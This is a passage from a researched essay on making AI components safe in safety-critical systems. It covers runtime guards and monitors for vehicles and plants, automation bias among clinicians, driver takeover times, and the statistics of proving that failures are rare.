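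The guarantee holds only if the assumed braking rate is right. If the road is wet and the car can slow at only 4 m/s², it needs about 68 metres to stop. A monitor that still waited until 50 metres would brake too late, and the car would hit the lorry at about 40 km/h. The engineers could always assume a wet road, but then the car would brake earlier than necessary on dry roads.

ASTM uses *coverage* to mean the situations in which both the monitor and the recovery function work. Some situations fall outside it. If another car stops across the lane only 20 metres ahead, the monitor detects it at once, but no recovery function can stop the car in that distance. The monitor reduces the harm, but in the worst case the car still hits the other one at about 65 km/h.

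### Does anyone have to verify the backup?

A recovery function that only brakes is fairly easy to analyse. An aircraft avoiding several others needs a more elaborate backup, which may be nearly as hard to verify as the component it replaces. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) distinguishes two approaches to this problem. In one, engineers put most of their verification effort into the backup controller, the monitor and the switching logic. In the other, they check the backup's plans while the system runs instead of assuming the backup is safe.

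*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that checks commands at run time. The system keeps an escape plan in reserve, such as a series of turns that ends with all the aircraft safely apart. Before it accepts a new command from the main controller, it checks that the backup controller has a safe escape plan for the situation that would follow. If the new plan fails the check, the system rejects the command and follows the plan it already has. Neither controller needs to be right every time, because the system acts only on plans that have passed the check.

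In one of their case studies, neural networks provably prevented collisions within groups of F-16 aircraft, even though the controllers occasionally issued unsafe commands. This goes further than Sha's sorting example, where engineers had to verify the slow program in advance. But the check must predict each aircraft's path, so the proof holds only if the predictions and measured positions are accurate enough.

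### What caution costs

A driver who follows the common two-second rule leaves 40 metres to the car in front at 72 km/h. The braking monitor requires 50, because it assumes that the car in front could stop instantly. In heavy traffic, other drivers would keep moving into the gap, and the monitor would keep braking. If the engineers assume instead that the car in front needs at least 25 metres to stop, the required gap falls to 25. The car can then drive in heavy traffic without constant braking, but it may hit the car in front if that car crashes into something and stops in a shorter distance.

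*Synergistic Simplex* (2026), by Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, including Sha, addresses this drawback. When a plan violates a limit, its safety layer sends that limit back to the model and requests another plan, whereas a conventional monitor just overrides the model. If the new plan satisfies the limit, the car follows it. Otherwise, the safety layer uses its own safe action. A car that would have stopped abruptly might instead slow down a little earlier. Bansal and colleagues prove that the selected action is always safe if the check never passes an unsafe action and a safe action is always available.

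Bansal and colleagues also let the safety layer use some of the model's output, which certification standards ordinarily prohibit. For example, it can use the model's lane markings to decide which obstacles matter. This is risky because a misplaced lane boundary could make the safety layer ignore an obstacle in the car's path. They derive formal conditions under which the original guarantees still hold. Lane detection is a favourable case because the model's lane detector and obstacle detector don't use each other's results. They may still use the same sensor, though, so glare could cause errors in both at once.

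### Obstacles the checker can't see

The braking monitor works only if the radar detects the lorry. Engineers can put a simple limit on a command. But to discover that the model has missed a pedestrian, the checker needs its own way of detecting pedestrians, and engineers use machine learning in order to do that well.

Bansal and colleagues describe an earlier design, *Perception Simplex*, that solves part of the problem. Its safety layer uses lidar and a conventional program that groups the laser reflections into objects. Engineers can work out geometrically which obstacles the program is guaranteed to detect. An obstacle at distance *x* must have a height *y* of at least

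*y* ≥ *kx* + *b*

where *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and the program. Suppose *k* is 0.01 and *b* is 0.2 metres. The guarantee then covers a person 1.7 metres tall up to 150 metres away, but an object half a metre tall, such as a person lying on the road, only within 30 metres. With the braking figures used above, a car can stop within 30 metres from about 52 km/h. If the engineers want to guarantee that it won't hit such an object, that is its maximum speed.

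This is a guarantee about perception that doesn't depend on the model, but it covers only whether an obstacle exists, not what it is. A car can brake for any solid object in its path without identifying it. But it also needs to recognise people who are not yet in its way, because a pedestrian on the pavement, unlike a statue, may step into the road. The same limit applies to the misread road sign. A braking envelope would keep a car doing 80 in a 30 zone from hitting a parked lorry, but it might not protect a child who ran out ten metres ahead.

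### The FAME monitor

In *Taming Silent Failures*, Yang and Wang (2025) tested FAME (Formal Assurance and Monitoring Environment), a framework for monitoring a model's output over time. Engineers write a safety rule in a mathematical language for describing how quantities change, and a tool turns the rule into a small monitoring program. In the experiment, the monitor used less than 0.1 per cent of the model's processor time.

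The model was YOLOv4, a neural network that finds objects in camera images, running in the driving simulator CARLA. The rule covered any object the network classified as a pedestrian within 30 metres ahead of the car. While the object stayed there, the network had to detect it with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90 per cent of frames.

Yang and Wang ran 100 ordinary scenarios and 100 difficult ones with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians. The network failed in 31 of the difficult runs without any internal sign of trouble. The monitor flagged 29 of these failures and raised no false alarms in the ordinary runs. In one of the flagged failures, a low sun blinded the camera for about a second and a half, and the network missed a pedestrian for 12 frames. The monitor raised an alarm because a pedestrian who had been close to the car had vanished from the output without leaving the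 area.

In both of the failures the monitor missed, the network had confidently classified a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. The monitor's rule applied only to objects labelled as pedestrians, so it didn't cover these cases. Yang and Wang call this a gap in the specification and propose a further rule, that the network must never label a real pedestrian as a statue. A monitor can check that rule in a simulator, which stores the true identity of every object, but on a real road it would need another way to recognise pedestrians.

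A similar problem arises when the network never detects a pedestrian. The monitor could flag the disappearance in the glare because the network had detected that pedestrian earlier. If the pedestrian had first come into view during the glare, there would have been no earlier detection, and so no disappearance for the monitor to flag.

The 93.5 per cent figure is also uncertain because it rests on only 31 failures, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 79 to 99 per cent. Yang and Wang set out to count a failure whenever the network's output broke their rule. The monitor looks for the same thing, so a high detection rate is unsurprising and doesn't show what share of all dangerous perception errors the monitor would catch. Some of the failures may not have been dangerous. In one flagged run, a mailbox partly hid a pedestrian and the network's confidence fell to 0.6 for three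 frames, but the network never lost the pedestrian.

The absence of false alarms is encouraging, but 100 runs are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of 3.6 per cent, or about one run in 28, which would be far too high if every alarm caused an emergency stop. Yang and Wang acknowledge most of these limits. They tested one model and one type of rule in one simulator, and they write that the framework is only as good as its specifications.

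Even if this result is taken at face value, catching 29 of 31 failures cuts silent failures by a factor of only about 15, while conventional electronics needs a factor of 100 to 10,000 for the strictest safety functions.

### Should assurance rest on the guard or on the model?

In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) argue that developers put too much effort into "safe AI" and too little into the "safe use of AI". In their account, engineers can assure conventional software because they know exactly how it works. Nobody understands a large model that well, and testing can't replace that understanding. They therefore recommend treating the model as an untrusted black box and placing guards around it, with several layers of defence so that no single failure can cause an accident.

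Bloomfield and Rushby add that a system with a specific purpose has specific hazards. Engineers can work out how much harm a delivery robot could do, and from that how dependable its guards must be. They can't do this for a model without knowing its use, because the same model might write poetry or control a pump. Bloomfield and Rushby consider making opaque models reliably behave as people intend "an intractable problem".

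Christian Agrell, who directs the AI research programme at DNV, a company that certifies ships, makes a similar case in *Vi må bygge systemer som tåler at KI feiler* ("We must build systems that tolerate AI failing"), a 2026 opinion article in Digi.no. An autonomous ship may misread its surroundings and choose a course towards a collision. Agrell wants independent monitoring and fixed limits that the AI can't cross. He thinks it is more useful to ask what could go wrong when an AI does a particular job than to ask whether the AI is safe.

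The opposing view is that the model itself has to be trustworthy. Its supporters can argue that a guard strict enough to make a poor model safe will intervene constantly. The guard's limits then determine the system's performance, whatever the model could have done, and the owner might as well have bought only the simple controller.

They can also point to the errors that guards miss. Suppose a model makes a dangerous error once every ten hours and its guard catches 99 per cent of them. One error then gets through every 1,000 hours. The strict end of the range for continuous safety functions is one in 100 million hours. Even with a guard that caught 99.99 per cent of errors, meeting that target would require a model that made a dangerous error only once in 10,000 hours. A better model therefore makes the whole system safer unless the guard covers a hazard completely.

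In *Designing Safety Critical Software Systems to Manage Inherent Uncertainty*, an older paper, Serban explains why a checker often can't catch every error. A vision system can name almost any object in the world, so no range check can reject a wrong name. Sometimes another measurement helps. If a drone's vision system reports a bird at an altitude where no birds fly, the altimeter reading shows that the report is wrong. Serban suggests making other components responsible for safety where they can ensure it, sharing that responsibility where they can check part of the output, and otherwise choosing a weaker algorithm that engineers can verify.

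Bloomfield and Rushby recognise the problem with perception and accept that a guard may itself need AI. In that case, they want it to work differently from the model and to be "demonstrably more reliable". But the safety of the system then depends on an AI component again. Someone must show that the guard is reliable and doesn't share the model's errors, and the evidence on models running in parallel suggests that shared errors are common.

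I find Bloomfield and Rushby's case convincing where an independent sensor can measure the danger, as with distance, speed, pressure or dose. There, a guard gives a guarantee that no amount of model training can match. The case is much weaker where the guard has to recognise the same things as the model. Engineers then need a better model as well as a guard, and a more reliable model also means fewer needless interventions. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) combines the two, using a Simplex design to cover the gap that remains after testing and verification, not to replace them.

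### Robots and industrial plants

Guards are well suited to factories, because engineers can control the surroundings and a robot can usually stop. Fraunhofer IKS's *Sicherheitsarchitektur für KI-Komponenten in der Produktion* (2026) describes a guard that the German research institute built for the industrial company Hitachi. A simulated robot arm had to carry a workpiece to a target without hitting a worker who entered its space in various ways. The arm's planner had learned by trial and error, which doesn't guarantee safety.

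The researchers listed what could go wrong with the planner and surrounded it with protective measures, which they call an *AI Safety Envelope*. In 10,000 simulated scenarios, each measure made the arm safer, and combining them made it safer than any measure alone did. This suggests the measures caught different errors. But the envelope sometimes stopped the arm when the planner would have finished safely on its own. Fraunhofer IKS judged the lost productivity acceptable, which is plausible for a robot that can start again after a short delay.

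Government agencies have given similar advice to the operators of power stations, water works and other infrastructure. On 3 December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight other agencies from seven countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. *Operational technology* means the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment, such as the valves in a treatment plant.

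The agencies write that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in these settings, because the models can invent plausible false information. They distinguish language models from smaller predictive models, which some industrial controllers already run for tasks such as spotting unusual readings. Language models usually run further from the machinery, in business systems that analyse plant data.

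Several of the agencies' recommendations amount to a Simplex design. Operators should define safe limits for their equipment and set thresholds at which control returns to a system without AI. Every process that uses AI should have a way to revert to conventional automation or manual control. The agencies also recommend limiting how much AI actively controls equipment without human involvement, and they warn that a problem may escalate before anyone notices it.

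They prefer designs in which the plant sends data to the AI system and the AI system has no standing connection back. If a language model can read a pump's temperature but can't send the pump a command, a false statement from the model can cause harm only if a person acts on it. This restriction is cruder than a guard, but it doesn't require judging whether a particular output is right.

The agencies also say that AI adds new failure states, which operators have to add to their existing safety procedures. For example, staff who rely on a model may lose the skill to run the plant by hand, which makes the manual fallback less dependable. The guidance is voluntary and leaves operators to choose the thresholds, which is the hardest part of designing a guard.

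### Which language-model outputs can a program check?

Bloomfield and Rushby note that conventional software can check the answers to some tasks that require AI. The best example is mathematical proof. A *proof checker* such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic, and the part of the checker that decides this is a fairly small program. The language model can make any number of mistakes, because the checker rejects an invalid proof however convincing it looks. This is Sha's sorting example on a larger scale, except that there is no slow but reliable program to find a proof when the model fails.

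The checker can't confirm that the theorem expresses what its author meant. Suppose an engineer wants to prove that a pump never exceeds the maximum daily dose, but writes a theorem that limits only each injection. The checker could accept a correct proof of that theorem, and the pump could still exceed the daily limit by giving too many injections.

Most other outputs are harder to check completely.

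| Output | What a simple program can check | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Every logical step | A theorem that doesn't express the user's intention |
| Computer code | Whether it compiles, passes tests or meets a formal specification | Faults that the tests or the specification don't cover |
| Database change | Permissions, the number of records affected, totals that must balance | A permitted change to the wrong record |
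| Drug dose | Whether it is within the range for the drug and the patient's weight | A wrong dose within that range |
| Air-traffic instruction | Whether the callsign belongs to an aircraft in the area | A missing condition, such as "after River" |
| Summary or advice | Format, and whether quotations appear in the source | False conclusions and important omissions |

For code, the strength of the check depends on the tests or specification the developers have written. Passing a set of tests is weak evidence that a program is correct, as the faulty repairs that passed a popular benchmark showed. A mathematical proof that a program meets its specification is much stronger evidence, but few programs have a complete specification. Developers can also limit the harm from code they can't verify. Running it in an isolated environment without network access prevents it from deleting the company's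 files, though it may still calculate a wrong answer.

Databases make it easy to check an action before it takes effect. Suppose an agent is refunding a customer £40. The database can make the change provisionally, in a *transaction*. A checker then confirms that the order exists, that nobody has refunded it already and that the refund is no larger than the original payment. If any check fails, the database cancels the whole transaction and the data stays as it was. Bulk changes can have limits too, so that an agent asked to remove a few old accounts can't delete 10,000 accounts.

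The checker would still approve a £40 refund for the wrong order if that order had cost at least £40, because it checks only the company's rules, which don't cover what the customer intended. Cancelling works only on changes inside the database, so the check has to come before the agent emails the customer or sends money to another bank.

Bloomfield and Rushby observe that correctness is hard even to specify for open-ended work such as research, correspondence and advice. They suggest developers can test some properties by running a model several times on slightly different inputs. For instance, a bank could change only the applicant's name on a loan application and see whether the model's recommendation changes. This can reveal bias, but not whether the recommendation was sound.

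When a model's text is hard to check, developers can sometimes check the action that follows from it instead. Suppose a model summarises a patient's record and leaves out a penicillin allergy. A program can confirm that every sentence quoted in the summary appears in the record, but it can't easily detect that the allergy is missing. If the hospital stores allergies in a separate list, its prescribing software can compare each new drug with that list and block the penicillin, whatever the summary contains.

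## Can a person catch what the software misses?

A hospital without a separate allergy list depends on a doctor to notice that the model's summary has left out a patient's penicillin allergy. Noticing a silent failure like this requires attention through hours or months in which almost nothing goes wrong. Designers also give people a different job, taking over when software stops, which requires skill at short notice.

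### The hardest moments and the least practice

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the operator's job in chemical plants and similar industries. A designer who thinks operators are unreliable automates as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer couldn't work out how to automate, which usually include handling emergencies. In an emergency, the operator needs more skill than usual but has had less practice.

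Bainbridge explained that a practised operator moves a plant to a new setting with a few smooth actions, while a rusty one overshoots and then can't tell whether the swings come from the fault or from the corrections. The rusty operator also lacks a current picture of the plant. People who ran plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but an operator who takes over in an emergency has no time to do that. The first operators of an automated plant can draw on skills they learned by running it manually, but their successors can't. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in operator training.

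Her case against human monitoring was stronger. Experiments on vigilance had shown that even highly motivated people can't watch effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An automatic alarm can replace the human monitor, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working.

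A good controller can also hide a fault by compensating for it. If a tank leaks, the controller opens the inlet wider, and the level looks normal until the inlet can't open any wider. Bainbridge therefore argued that "automatic systems should fail obviously".

### Taking over a car

Researchers usually measure *takeover time* from the car's request to the driver's first deliberate input, such as turning the wheel by more than two degrees. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on the subject. The average in one large collection of results was 2.72 seconds, during which a car at 130 km/h travels 98 metres. The averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Drivers generally respond faster when the situation is urgent, so the longest times probably come from tests with little urgency. But in most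 studies some drivers took far longer than the average, and a car designed around the average would give them too little time.

Drivers also need time after they touch the wheel. Liang and colleagues compared recommended warning times with observed takeover times and found that the recommendations left drivers about 6 seconds to deal with the situation. Many experiments give distracted drivers 7 seconds in all, which may be too short. But drivers may take a very early warning for a false alarm and not respond.

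Real cars can give much less warning. In road tests for *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025), two cars signaled the driver to take over only about half a second before leaving their lane. A warning that late is useless to a driver who wasn't already watching the road.

Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, analysed 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers on real roads. Their cars had partial automation, which the driver must supervise at all times. In 2,031 of the takeovers, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. In 78.5 per cent of these cases, the time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) fell lower in the five seconds after the automation switched off than in the five seconds before.

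The drivers didn't necessarily make matters worse. A car 20 metres behind another and closing at 5 m/s is four seconds from a collision. That time keeps falling until the car is decelerating, relative to the one ahead, at more than 5²/20, or 1.25 m/s², and a driver needs a moment to brake that hard. In takeovers that involved braking, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the automation switched off. A car therefore still needs working collision protection while the driver is taking over.

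### Noticing a silent failure at the wheel

Drivers catch some silent failures. Wang and Zhou reviewed 323 takeovers in which the car was rapidly approaching a vehicle in its path. In 97 of them, the vehicle was visible on video but missing, late or inconsistent in the car's own data. The recordings don't identify the cause. They also come only from takeovers, so they can't show how often the car and driver both miss the same thing.

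Drivers in a simulator usually caught silent failures in *From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026). The 48 drivers faced failures in which the automation gave no warning of a hazard, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car. They failed to take over in 32 of 218 events, about 15 per cent. The average margin was only 1.1 seconds, and drivers did worse at night and when something hid the hazard at first. They had rehearsed a silent failure beforehand and then met six in one drive, so a commuter whose car hasn't made a serious mistake for months would probably do worse.

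### Automation bias

A reviewer with plenty of time can still make mistakes because of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard evidence against it.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025. It involved 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations.

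Physicians who received only sound advice scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received flawed advice on three of the six cases scored 73.3. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the flawed advice lowered scores only on those three cases, the loss on them was about 28 points. Using the model was optional, but about 70 per cent of participants in both groups used it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

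Three experiments in radiology show how much experience protects people:

- In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.
- Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 trainee radiologists 15 written breast-imaging cases, each with a right or wrong estimate of the cancer risk. The trainees had to choose what to do next, such as a biopsy.
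- In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers judged 20 brain scans twice, once with AI and once without. In some scans the AI marked an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery, that wasn't there.

| Task and measure | Readers | Comparison | With wrong AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms rated correctly | Inexperienced | 79.7% (right advice) | 19.8% |
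| | Moderately experienced | 81.3% (right advice) | 24.8% |
| | Very experienced | 82.3% (right advice) | 45.5% |
| Correct next step in breast-imaging cases | Early trainees | 77.3% (right advice) | 45.3% |
| | Advanced trainees | 90.7% (right advice) | 89.3% |
| Scans without an aneurysm rated unremarkable | Inexperienced | 63.3% (no AI) | 23.3% |
| | Moderately experienced | 60.0% (no AI) | 46.7% |
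| | Very experienced | 63.3% (no AI) | 63.3% |

Most of these comparisons overstate the harm done by wrong advice, because part of the gap is help that right advice would have given. Even a reader who ignores wrong advice misses that help. The aneurysm study avoids this problem by comparing the same readers with and without AI, and its novices still did far worse when the AI reported false findings. However, each of its percentages rests on only 30 readings.

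Experience helps, but it isn't a reliable safeguard. In the mammography experiment, very experienced radiologists still got more than half of the wrongly labelled images wrong. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review, cautions that this experiment measured responses to a simulated system, so the figures don't apply directly to hospitals. Bainbridge's point about successors is also relevant, since the advanced trainees had learned to read breast images in a dedicated rotation. If a hospital lets software do the early work, it may train fewer people who can overrule the software.

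Warnings seem to have limited effect. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (2026) describes an experiment in which clinicians followed wrong advice about chest X-rays even though they knew the system was unreliable. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer more when an answer is harder to verify. This is a concern for language-model summaries, because verifying one properly can mean reading the whole record.

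### Rare errors and frequent alarms

In the physician trial and the main part of the mammography experiment, 30 to 50 per cent of the recommendations were wrong. A product that made so many mistakes would soon lose its users' trust. With a more accurate product, a reviewer may approve hundreds of correct answers between errors, and each correct answer makes the next check seem less worthwhile. Dratsch and colleagues needed only ten correct suggestions to establish their system's credibility.

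People also overlook things they aren't looking for. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* describes an experiment in which 24 radiologists searched CT scans for lung nodules. The last scan contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule, and about 83 per cent of the radiologists missed it.

An alarm can direct attention to the doubtful cases, but when errors are rare, most alarms are false, as with the detectors for unfamiliar images. Suppose a language model drafts 10,000 prescriptions and 50 contain a dangerous error. A monitor flags 90 per cent of the dangerous drafts and 4 per cent of the sound ones. The pharmacist gets 45 true alarms and 398 false ones, so about one alarm in ten is real.

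If the developers improve the model until only five drafts in 10,000 are dangerous, the same monitor will raise four or five true alarms and 400 false ones, so only about one alarm in 90 will be real. The prescriptions will be much safer, but the pharmacist will have nearly as many alarms to read and far less reason to take any of them seriously. For one alarm in ten to be real again, the monitor's false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.4 per cent.

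If the pharmacist responds by dismissing alarms after a glance, as the Therac-25 operator did with "Malfunction 54", the true ones go too.

### What helps?

Showing people how uncertain an answer is can help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 72 physicians trained in AI worked through six cases with recommendations from a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations again contained deliberate errors. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical rating with a red, amber or green light. The ratings came from three language models of different families.

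That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a confidence interval of 1.4 to 13.9. The trial can't separate the effect of the benchmark figure from that of the lights. Qazi and colleagues also planted the errors themselves, and other models may detect planted errors more easily than errors they share with ChatGPT. A green light on a shared error could make a physician even less likely to question it, and a model's own confidence score would carry a similar risk.

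In the driving simulator, Wang and colleagues projected information onto the drivers' view of the road. Boxes around the objects the car had detected made drivers more aware of the situation, so a pedestrian without a box could stand out. Adding the car's planned path raised trust the most, but drivers who saw both displays were less aware than those who saw only the boxes. The displays had no clear direct effect on whether drivers took over, although greater awareness was associated with more successful takeovers.

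Another option is to keep the person involved in the work. George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, tested 24 drivers in a simulator whose automation sometimes steered silently towards a motorcyclist. Drivers reacted faster when they shared the steering with the automation throughout than when one handed over to the other. The study defined a reaction differently for each mode, which may account for part of the difference. But drivers who shared the steering also kept a larger margin from the motorcyclist, which was measured the same way in both modes.

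A reviewer can also commit to a judgement before seeing the machine's, as participants did in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a 2025 study of X-ray interpretation. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points after correct AI feedback and fell by 4.8 points after incorrect feedback, or 9.6 points among students. These losses are much smaller than those in the mammography experiment, but the tasks differed, and the reported results include no group that saw the AI's answer first. Judging first at least leaves a record of what the person thought, so a hospital can see who changed a right answer to a wrong one, but it uses up much of the time that the software was supposed to save.

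Managers can test vigilance by planting known errors. Airport security software does this by adding images of weapons to X-rays of bags. A pharmacy could plant wrong doses in the drafts, as long as software reliably removes any that the pharmacist misses. If the pharmacist catches 60 out of 100, the true catch rate for errors of that kind is probably between 50 and 70 per cent.

Planted errors also make mistakes more frequent, which might keep reviewers more alert. But Bainbridge advised against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it. She cited a study in which performance was worse with a computer's help, because operators still made the decisions and had the extra work of checking the computer. Telling reviewers straight away which errors were planted may limit the loss of trust.

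### When does a reviewer count as a safety layer?

In a safety calculation, a designer can credit a reviewer only with the share of errors the reviewer catches in practice. A SIL 1 function, the lowest grade, has to work on at least 90 per cent of demands. The simulator drivers took over in about 85 per cent of events, and the very experienced radiologists overcame fewer than half of the wrong suggestions, so neither group would qualify. A reviewer who catches half of a model's errors is still useful, but the designer should assume only that the reviewer halves the number of errors that get through, even where a law requires human oversight.

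The pharmacist is better placed than most reviewers to catch what the software misses. A prescription can usually wait a few minutes, and the pharmacist can look up the patient's weight and allergies in the original record, work out the dose independently and refuse to dispense the drug. Regular practice keeps the skill fresh, and planted errors show how well the check works. But if the pharmacist sees only the model's draft, the review is little better than checking that the dose falls within a set range, and with 400 false alarms in a day, the pharmacist may not have time to do even that.

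A driver can't be relied on to catch a steering fault that takes the car out of its lane in under a second. Bainbridge thought that failures which develop within a few seconds need a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. She wrote that engineers should not build the process if they can't provide such a response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

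## How much testing would show that silent errors are rare enough?

When nobody can step in, as with a steering fault that lasts under a second, developers have to show that the automatic system is reliable enough by itself. The obvious way is to run it many times and count the failures. This works well for modest targets, but halving the permitted failure rate doubles the number of trials needed, and somebody has to know the right answer for every trial.

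### The rule of three

Suppose a component fails on each trial with an unknown probability *p*, and the trials are independent. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If testers see no failures, they can rule out any value of *p* that would have given such a clean run less than a 5 per cent chance. The largest value they can't rule out satisfies

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

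*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

After *n* trials without a failure, testers can say with 95 per cent confidence that the component fails at most about 3/*n* of the time, which is 1 per cent for 300 trials. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. One failure raises the limit to about 4.7/*n*, and two raise it to about 6.3/*n*.

To show that a road-sign classifier is wrong less than once in 10,000 readings, its developers need 30,000 independent readings, all of them correct. A company can do that, but the strictest continuous safety functions are allowed only 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour, and showing that would take three billion hours of testing. That is about 340,000 years, or 340 years with a thousand copies running day and night.

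A component that only just meets its target will also probably fail the test. A classifier with an error rate of exactly one in 10,000 has a 5 per cent chance of getting 30,000 readings in a row right, while one that errs a tenth as often has a 74 per cent chance.

Working out the right answers for a test can take more work than running the trials. To show that a language model leaves an allergy out of fewer than one patient summary in 10,000, doctors would have to compare 30,000 summaries with the original records. At ten minutes each, that is 5,000 hours of work.

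### The limits of testing alone

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why aviation uses a target of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, that rate gives about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure. An aircraft has many critical systems, so a target this strict is reasonable for each one.

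In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli (1993) worked out how long it would take to test a system with a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. On average, one copy would run for more than a million years before its first failure, and 10,000 copies running at once would take 114 years to produce one. They then looked for shortcuts.

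One approach was to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In an earlier experiment, the chance that a program would fail on a given input fell from 98 per cent after the first fix to 0.08 per cent after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the flight target after 23 fixes. But the remaining bugs would cause failures less and less often, so finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

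Another was to test faster than real time, which can work for a system that seldom has to act. If a program handles one input a day and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, the expected test takes 1.3 years. A flight-control program handles ten or more inputs a second, so testers gain nothing unless they can run it much faster than it runs in the aircraft.

Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion by another route. Suppose an observer has no prior knowledge of a program and watches it run for *t*₀ hours without a failure. On their analysis, the chance that it will run for another *t* hours without one is

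*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

If software has run for 1,000 hours without failing, there is an even chance that it will fail in the next 1,000. To have an even chance that it will run for a billion hours without failing, testers must first observe a billion hours without a failure. Researchers warn that a fix can add a new fault, and that nobody can put a limit on how bad the new fault might be.

People often cite the 1993 paper for a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini deny having set one and say that the limit depends on the system and on how much testing its owner can afford. By then, faster computers had made very long simulated tests possible, but such tests move the doubt to the simulator and to the *oracle*, the person or program that decides whether each output was right.

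### What prior evidence adds

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it. They may have proved that its braking monitor works, for example, or have years of records from a similar product. Bayesian statistics can combine such evidence with test results, but it normally requires engineers to assign a probability to every possible failure rate. Few could justify all those numbers, and the answer depends heavily on them when a test produces no failures.

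*Conservative Bayesian inference* requires much less. Assessors state only the beliefs they can defend, and the method calculates the most pessimistic conclusion consistent with them. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies it to driverless cars. In 2013, US traffic killed about 1.09 people per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a driverless car would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was at least as safe.

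Now suppose that earlier evidence makes assessors 90 per cent confident that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers. In the worst case that fits this belief, there are nine chances in ten that the car is exactly 100 times safer and one in ten that it is very slightly worse than people. The odds in its favour are 9 to 1, and 95 per cent confidence requires 19 to 1. Every mile without a death improves the odds a little, and after *n* miles they are

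9 × exp(1.08 × 10⁻⁸ × *n*)

The odds reach 19 to 1 after 69 million miles, a quarter of what the rule of three requires. If the assessors start out 10 per cent confident, the odds begin at 1 to 9 and the car needs 476 million miles to reach 19 to 1, more than the rule of three requires.

A single death would drastically raise the distance the confident assessors need, to about 1.6 billion miles in total by the same method. They have said only that the car is probably at least 100 times safer, and the worst case consistent with that belief is that a car meeting this standard would be almost perfect. A death would be extremely unlikely in such a car, so it would be strong evidence that the car doesn't meet the standard.

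The method therefore can't replace the earlier evidence. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an observer who wants to finish 1,000 hours of testing with even odds of a million failure-free hours must believe in almost those odds before testing starts. A developer's good record helps less than one might expect. If a company's last ten products all met their targets and nothing else is known, Littlewood and Strigini's formula still gives a one in 12 chance that the next will miss its target.

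### Why models are harder to test

All these calculations assume that the tests resemble real use. Suppose the sign classifier reads 30,000 test signs correctly, but only 300 of them are snowy. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.01 per cent for its overall error rate, but 1 per cent for its error rate on snowy signs. In a winter when 40 per cent of signs are snowy, its overall error rate could therefore be 0.4 per cent, 40 times the limit calculated from the whole test.

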